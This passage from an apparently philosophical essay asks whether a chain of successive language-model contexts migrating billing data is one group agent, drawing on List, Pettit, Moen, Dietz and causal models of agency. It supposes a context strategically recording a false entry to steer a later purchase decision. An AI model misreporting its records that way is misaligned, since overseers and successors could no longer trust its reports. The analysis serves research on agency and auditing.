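- **Co-instantiation.** There is at least one step in the window at which all the commitments are active together.

A commitment counts as active only if it can affect the next output. A rule in a file that the context hasn't opened is stored but not active.

Their theorem says that if all the commitments are active together at some step, then each of them is active at some step, but the reverse doesn't follow. In symbols, with ◇ meaning "at some step in the window",

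◇(*p* and *q*) implies ◇*p* and ◇*q*, but not the other way round.

A sequence of two steps is enough to prove this. If *p* holds only at one step and *q* only at the other, both have occurred, but never together.

Suppose C3 is running out of disk space and its harness clears old tool results very quickly. In one call, C3 opens the record and reads that it must not delete anything until the new database passes its checks. The harness clears that text before the next call, in which C3 opens the check log and sees that 22 balances are still wrong. C3 knows that the checks have failed but no longer has the rule against deleting anything until they pass, so it deletes the old invoices.

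An auditor could easily miss the problem. If the auditor asked C3 when it may delete the old data, C3 would open the record and answer correctly. It would also answer correctly if asked whether the checks had passed, because it would open the log. The auditor might conclude that the chain held both the rule and the belief, even though no context had considered them together.

Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to show this. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every commitment occurs. Strong persistence is the share in which they are all active together, so it can never be higher than weak persistence. If both of C3's entries occurred in nine windows out of ten but were active together in only four, weak persistence would be 0.9 and strong persistence would be 0.4.

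Even the strong score can be too high, because the entries might be active together at one step and gone by the time C3 deletes the invoices. The tester can avoid this by limiting the window to the deletion step, which makes the two scores the same. A high score still wouldn't prove that C3 acts on the entries, since some of the trading agents ignored their goal even though they had it in view at every step.

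Joint activity is especially important for the second server, because settling that question requires P, Q and the link between them together. A summary that kept only two of the three would score 67 per cent for retention but be useless for this decision.

This suggests a better test of group rationality than those above, which mostly track one instruction, one goal or one name at a time. A tester could log the text of every model call, ask many copies of C3 about the server, and vary which entries are active. If C3 rejects the server when it lacks one of the entries and accepts it when it has all three, the chain's earlier judgments lead it to a conclusion it wouldn't have reached alone. The closest existing result is probably the experiment with the revoked signing key, where an agent was far less likely to publish a faulty library once software tied each verdict to the facts it depended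 on. But the software followed those links for the agent, so we still don't know how often a context would follow them by itself.

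## Deciding between one lasting agent and a series of short-lived ones

Suppose C3 buys the second server because the record implies that the firm needs it. A lasting agent that had already accepted P and Q may have drawn the conclusion, or three short-lived agents may have worked in turn, the last of which read a file and did what it implied. Both accounts fit what happened, so we can choose between them by asking which better predicts what the contexts will do when something changes.

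List and Pettit's view of groups already relies on a test of this kind. As Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency*, their view follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a system as an agent if treating it as one is the best way to interpret its behaviour. When we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, assume that it will act rationally, and see whether our predictions hold. When we take the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from its components, which in a group are its members. Moen's earlier paper, *Redundant Group Agency*, gives Dennett's example of a chess computer. A decent player can predict the computer's next move by asking what a rational opponent would do, but predicting it from the circuits might be impossible.

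The physical stance is much easier to take with contexts than with chess computers or people, because a tester who has C3's full text can run many copies of C3 and count what they do. The counts would probably predict C3's behavior better than any theory about the chain, but the tester can get them only after C2 has finished its part of the record, and they don't by themselves show which parts of the text mattered. Comparing two forecasters who know less is more informative. One knows what the chain has accepted and assumes that it will act accordingly, while the other knows only how the model tends to answer each question on its own.

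### Agents and pretenders

Good predictions in a single case aren't enough. In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes real group agents from groups that only look like agents partly by robustness, which requires an agent to keep pursuing its purposes across varied circumstances. If the billing job ends with every balance correct, the data might just have been easy to move. The evidence would be better if the balances were also correct after the tester changed a file format, filled a disk, or ended C2 halfway through an invoice.

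Pettit also thinks it is important that we can deal with a group as a person. The group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments with others, as individual people can. He denies that they are fictions behind which individuals act. To make a group as rational as any agent needs to be, its members have to give it an identity and integrity of its own.

The billing chain made something like a commitment when C2 told customers that the new system would open on Monday. Suppose a customer tells C3 that she has arranged her own work around that date. If C3 treats the date as the chain's own promise, it will try to keep it, or else tell her early and explain the delay. If C3 replies that some earlier process must have said so, then she was only ever dealing with whichever context was running. The legal promise is the firm's in either case, so another possibility is that the chain may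 simply be speaking for the firm.

A chain that handled promises badly might still be a simpler sort of agent, since List's conditions for agency also cover animals, which can't sign contracts. But the firm would have no good reason to let such a chain speak to customers.

### Agency in a causal model

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize the test of prediction in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They describe a system by its variables, such as an action and a reward, and by the mechanisms that determine how each variable behaves. The mechanism behind a decision is a policy, a rule for choosing.

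A utility function *U* assigns a number to each possible outcome. For any setting *c* of all the other mechanisms, a standard of rationality determines which policies a rational agent with that utility could adopt. The main standard in the paper is best response, which allows only policies that maximise the expected value of *U* given *c*. A decision mechanism is an agent with utility *U* if, in every setting, its policy is one the standard allows.

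This definition alone is too broad. If *U* gives the same number to every outcome, every policy maximises it, so even a stone counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings. A chain that moved the payments the same way whatever the firm wanted would fail this condition.

A group is a collective agent if a simple model with one agent matches the detailed model of its members. Let *y* be a change to the members' mechanisms, ω(*y*) the same change translated into the terms of the simple model, and τ the translation of outcomes. The requirement is that

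τ(outcome of *y* in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(*y*) in the simple model

for every change that the translation covers, including no change at all. Where outcomes are uncertain, their probabilities must match. A model that fits only what the group has already done can fail this test, because it may give wrong answers once somebody intervenes.

The paper's first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses whichever action the critic predicts will bring the most reward, and the critic tries to make its predictions accurate. Neither has the reward as its utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that action 1 leads to a good state 70 per cent of the time and action 0 does so 20 per cent of the time. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.66 for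 action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.34 for action 1 and 0.74 for action 0, so the actor switches to action 0. A single agent with the reward as its utility would have made the same choices in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in general, their one-step version of the system chooses as such an agent would.

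Agents that share a goal don't always act as a single agent would. In another of their examples, two agents with the same utility each choose 0 or 1. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If each takes the other's choice as fixed, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. The two agents would do the same if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice.

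C1 and C2 could get stuck in the same way if they arranged invoices in parallel without seeing each other's work. If they work in turn, C1 can pick the better arrangement and expect C2 to follow it, since C2 will read what C1 did and would gain nothing from mixing two arrangements. Two contexts might therefore act as one agent when they run in sequence, even if they aren't one when they run in parallel.

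Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the translation, a group isn't a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system. This matters for chains because the model's weights stay fixed throughout the job. If a tester counts only the model as C3's policy and treats the record as something C3 observes, the policy never changes, and the result could rule out the chain as an agent however sensibly it behaves. It seems better to count the entries in force as part of the policy, because they determine how a context responds to what it finds in the databases. New instructions or evidence can then change the policy by changing the entries.

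The paper suggests applying the framework to language-model agents that interact through shared memory, but it reports no experiment with them. Its measurements come from simulated voters.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. If *q* is the country's pollution and *Q* is the world's, a citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might.

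The simple model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as an agent with a utility of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled changes to learn how changes to citizens would alter the countries' preferences, then tested the predictions on 500 others. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change. Errors are average absolute values, summed over the five countries.

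| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best policy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
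| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides for the country | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The setup partly guaranteed the VCG result, because the citizens' utilities add up to a utility of exactly the form the simple model assumes. The country is therefore an agent in the paper's sense, and the remaining error comes from learning. The median result is more informative because the setup didn't guarantee it. Under the random dictator, pollution depends heavily on who is drawn, which the network can't predict from the changes to citizens' tastes.

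The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the changes. The detailed model of the citizens generated the true outcomes, so it would have had no error. The simulation therefore shows that a model of countries can be almost as accurate as a model of citizens, but not that it predicts better. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend the simple model for other reasons, such as when the detailed one takes too much computation or when nobody can try out new changes on the real group.

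### Rule by whichever context is on duty

A chain in which each context decides as it likes resembles the simulated countries under a random dictator. The simulation contained no language models, so this is only an analogy, but a small calculation shows how the same failure could arise in a chain.

The invented model from the start of the billing job concludes "reissue" in 70 per cent of runs and "separate charge" in 30 per cent. Suppose C1 records a verdict and a forecaster must predict C3's verdict on the same kind of invoice. If C3 always follows the record, a forecaster who predicts the recorded verdict is always right, while one who ignores the record and always predicts "reissue" is right 70 per cent of the time. If C3 decides afresh, predicting the recorded verdict is right only when two independent runs agree, which happens 58 per cent of the time. Relying on the record then makes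 the forecast worse than ignoring it, just as treating countries as agents made forecasts worse under the random dictator.

Suppose C3 follows the record with probability *k* and otherwise decides afresh. A forecaster who reads the record is right with probability *k* + 0.58(1 − *k*), which exceeds 0.70 when *k* is above about 0.29. So even if contexts followed the record only a third of the time, forecasts based on it would beat the simple baseline. A tester should therefore report how much the forecasts beat the baseline by, not just that they beat it.

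The analogy fails where contexts are more alike than the simulated citizens. If 99 per cent of runs produced "reissue", a chain controlled by whichever context was active would be very predictable, but its consistency would have nothing to do with the record. A country with one permanent dictator would also be predictable, but Moen points out that such a group isn't an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. Prediction therefore has to be tested on questions where the record and the active context favour different answers.

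### A matching test for the billing chain

Whether to buy the second server is a suitable test question, because the record can imply a purchase that every context would reject. Suppose that C3 buys the server in 10 per cent of runs when it is asked without being shown the chain's decisions, or in 5 per cent if its own instructions tell it to save money. The tester prepares four versions of C3's text, writes down both forecasts for each, and then runs many copies. The table gives invented results for two chains, one that follows its record and one that the context on duty controls.

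| Version of C3's text | Forecast from the chain's decisions | Forecast from C3 alone | Chain that keeps to its record | Chain ruled by the context on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record accepts P, Q and the link | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| The record says the move may run to Monday | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C3's own instructions add "save money where you can" | 100% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| The record has new wording but the same content | 100% | 10% | 85% | 15% |

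For the chain that keeps to its record, the forecast from the chain's decisions is off by about 14 percentage points on average, and the forecast from C3 alone is off by about 58. For the other chain, the first forecast is off by about 68 points and the second by about 4.

The second row changes one of the chain's goals, and a non-trivial agent has to respond to that. The third changes a single member, much as the simulated tax changed single citizens. The chain's choice should stay the same there because the question is already settled in the record, but if the choice of server were still open, C3's thrift could properly decide it. The last row tests whether C3 responds to what the entries mean. Some agents that inherited another agent's transcript seem to have copied its pattern of behaviour, and a successor like that might change its answer when only the wording changes.

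A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that C3 just follows whatever its file says, as it would if the file came from a stranger, so we don't need a lasting agent to explain its behaviour. The test above can't rule this out because it measures only how a context uses what it inherits.

The tester therefore has to look at earlier contexts too. Suppose the tester tells C1 that its successor won't be able to open the old manual. If C1 then copies out the page on reissued invoices, it has changed its behavior because of what a later context will need. Now suppose C2's space is nearly full, so writing a careful note means moving fewer invoices itself. If C2 writes the note when C3 will need it and skips it otherwise, that behavior is directly predicted by a model in which the chain pursues a single goal, but not by one in which each context works through its own part of the list.

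Even so, three good colleagues might behave this way without forming a fourth agent. The case for treating the chain as one agent would be stronger if a single short description, consisting of the accepted entries and the firm's goal, predicted how every context behaves, and still did so after the tester replaced one context with another. This evidence comes in degrees and can differ between questions. For example, a chain might behave as one agent when it handles balances and as three when it names files.

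### Whether the members explain everything

List and Pettit argue that we can't explain what a group does from its members' attitudes alone, because the same attitudes lead to different decisions under different procedures. Moen replies that this holds only if the members vote honestly. In his example, a committee has to decide whether an academic should get tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks she is only a good researcher, and C thinks she is only a good teacher. Each member knows how the others will vote.

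| Procedure | Everyone votes honestly | Members care most about the outcome | Members care most about the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on research and teaching, then infer the result | Tenure | No tenure | Tenure |
| Vote directly on tenure | No tenure | No tenure | Tenure |

If B and C care most about refusing tenure, they vote against the candidate on both research and teaching, and she loses under the first procedure too. If they care most about the committee's stated reasons, they vote for tenure under the second procedure so that their true views on research and teaching stand. Once members vote strategically, the procedure makes no difference, and their priorities explain the result. Moen concludes that it is better to leave the group agent out of the explanation and look at the individuals.

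He has a separate reply for groups that settle conflicts by discussion, a method Pettit favours. In these groups, the members choose which judgment to give up, so the outcome reflects their bargaining. This reply also affects the billing chain, because its contexts decide whether new evidence is good enough to reopen an entry.

Strategic voting can also leave a group with beliefs that its members know to be false. B and C's tactics commit the committee to the view that the candidate is a bad researcher and a bad teacher, although two of the three members think well of her on each point. Similarly, if C1 recorded not-P just to avoid buying the server, a forecaster who treated the chain as one agent would see an odd mistake about what the staff need. A forecaster would have to look at C1's priorities to see the reason for it. A tester can check for this by telling C1 to save money and seeing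 whether its factual entries change when the evidence hasn't.

How far Moen's argument applies to a chain depends on how much the contexts have to gain by misreporting. If the developer grades each context's part separately, C1 has a motive to misreport. If all the contexts care only about correct balances, C1 has much less reason to, although it might still distort the record because it distrusts its successors' judgment.

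An entry also outlasts the motives behind it. In a committee, B and C are still there to vote tactically next time, but C1 has ended by the time C3 reads its entry. Unless the record reveals C1's motives, C3 can respond only to the entry's content. So C1's private aims may explain why the chain accepted P, but predicting what the chain will do about the server requires knowing that it accepted P and whether its contexts keep to what it has accepted. Moen's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the chain controls how it forms its judgments than against the claim that those judgments later guide it.

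### Whether a group agent has to be rational

All these tests require the chain to be fairly rational. The economist Robert Sugden has questioned whether group agents must be rational, and one could go further and treat group agency as non-rational. Consistency would then be the wrong thing to look for. Companies often seem to operate with contradictory policies, and we still say that they want things.

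A test based on prediction can allow for some of this. If a builder always finishes a week later than promised, we can predict the builder's behavior quite well by assuming an agent that wants contracts and is too optimistic about dates. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the standard of rationality open, so a tester could replace best response with a standard that allows choices close to the best, or with a particular rule of thumb. But under a standard loose enough to allow every response, everything would count as an agent. The tester should therefore specify the expected flaw in advance, in a claim that results could refute, such as "The chain pursues correct balances but gives too much weight to recent entries."

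We may also be able to explain predictable behaviour without beliefs or goals. If C3 simply imitates the last page of its text, we can predict it from that habit, and saying that the chain wants something adds nothing. On Lewis-Martin's account, which doesn't require beliefs, the chain might still be an agent if it maintained itself and acted towards some goal. Pettit holds that any agent must be rational, so someone who drops that requirement can still call the chain an agent but is no longer asking whether it has a mind in Pettit's sense.

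### One agent, interrupted

Even if the chain does well on all these tests, one could still deny that it is a *group* agent. C1, C2 and C3 run the same model with the same weights, so they may be a single individual whom the harness keeps interrupting, like someone with severe memory loss who works from notes.

This objection accepts that there is one lasting agent and disputes only what kind it is. It is most plausible when the contexts would always agree, since a procedure then has little to reconcile, and less plausible when C1 and C2 disagree about the invoices because they have read different things. The same weights also run other customers' jobs at the same time, and some of those runs may reach the opposite conclusion about reissued invoices. If the weights made all these runs one agent, that agent would often contradict itself. Something narrower has to connect C1 with C3, and the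 record is the obvious candidate.

A tester can try to separate the effects of the weights and the record by changing one at a time. If a different model takes over as C3 with the record intact and still keeps to the chain's decisions, the chain doesn't need the same weights to continue. If the new model ignores the record, this shows that the chain relied on the old model's tendency to follow notes, but not that the old model was one interrupted individual.

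In work on temporal parts, Dietz questions whether being one individual rules out being several agents. Many philosophers hold that people extend through time as they do through space, so that you have a part that exists only during your twenties. Dietz imagines someone who begins to exist with exactly the body and mind you had at the start of some five-year period, lives through an exact copy of those years, and then ceases to exist. That person would clearly be an agent. If being an agent depends only on what something is like in itself, your own five-year part is an agent too.

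With contexts, we can make this comparison in practice, because a harness can run a copy of C2 as a one-off job, with the same text and no successor. If the one-off is an agent, it is hard to see why C2 would stop being one because C3 comes afterwards. Dietz considers a possible reply, taken from the philosopher Ted Sider's account of consciousness, that a large part of an agent doesn't itself count as an agent because it belongs to something bigger. Dietz answers that even then we might wonder why this should matter, since the part is otherwise just like an agent.

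Dietz also argues that a person and their parts can have different reasons. A sacrifice today for a reward in ten years may be good for you as a whole, but the part of you that makes the sacrifice won't be there to enjoy the reward. C2 is in a similar position when it gives up space to write notes for C3, if it has reason to care about its own score. If it has reason to care only about correct balances, there is no conflict, because the balances matter just as much whichever context completes them.

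Another of Dietz's cases suggests that, for such shared aims, it may not matter whether C1 and C3 are one agent or two. In this case, the climate machine's two buttons must be pressed at once, and they are on opposite sides of the room. You, aged twenty, meet a time-traveller who seems to be your older self, and you agree that you ought to press them together. Then you discover that you are two different people. Dietz thinks this gives you no reason to change your minds, because the point of pressing the buttons was never to benefit one of you in particular. By the same reasoning, C1 and C3 ought to treat customers' invoices alike whether they are members of a group or stages of an individual. But the case is about what the two people ought to do, and having good reason to press the buttons together doesn't mean that they have beliefs as a pair.

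Temporal parts also create a difficulty for Moen. He says in *Redundant Group Agency* that his argument depends on groups, unlike individual people, being made up of several agents, a distinction he defends. If Dietz is right, people are made up of several agents too, and these can act strategically towards one another, as when you give away the biscuits so that your later self can't eat them. We don't usually conclude that the person is redundant and only the temporal parts explain anything. Moen accepts that if the distinction fails and we can still successfully treat people as agents, we may be able to justify group agency as well. Dietz claims only that there are good reasons to take temporal parts seriously as agents, so the distinction may hold. But someone who uses Moen's argument against the chain can't also say that the contexts are just one individual with interruptions, because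 there would then be no group for the argument to eliminate.
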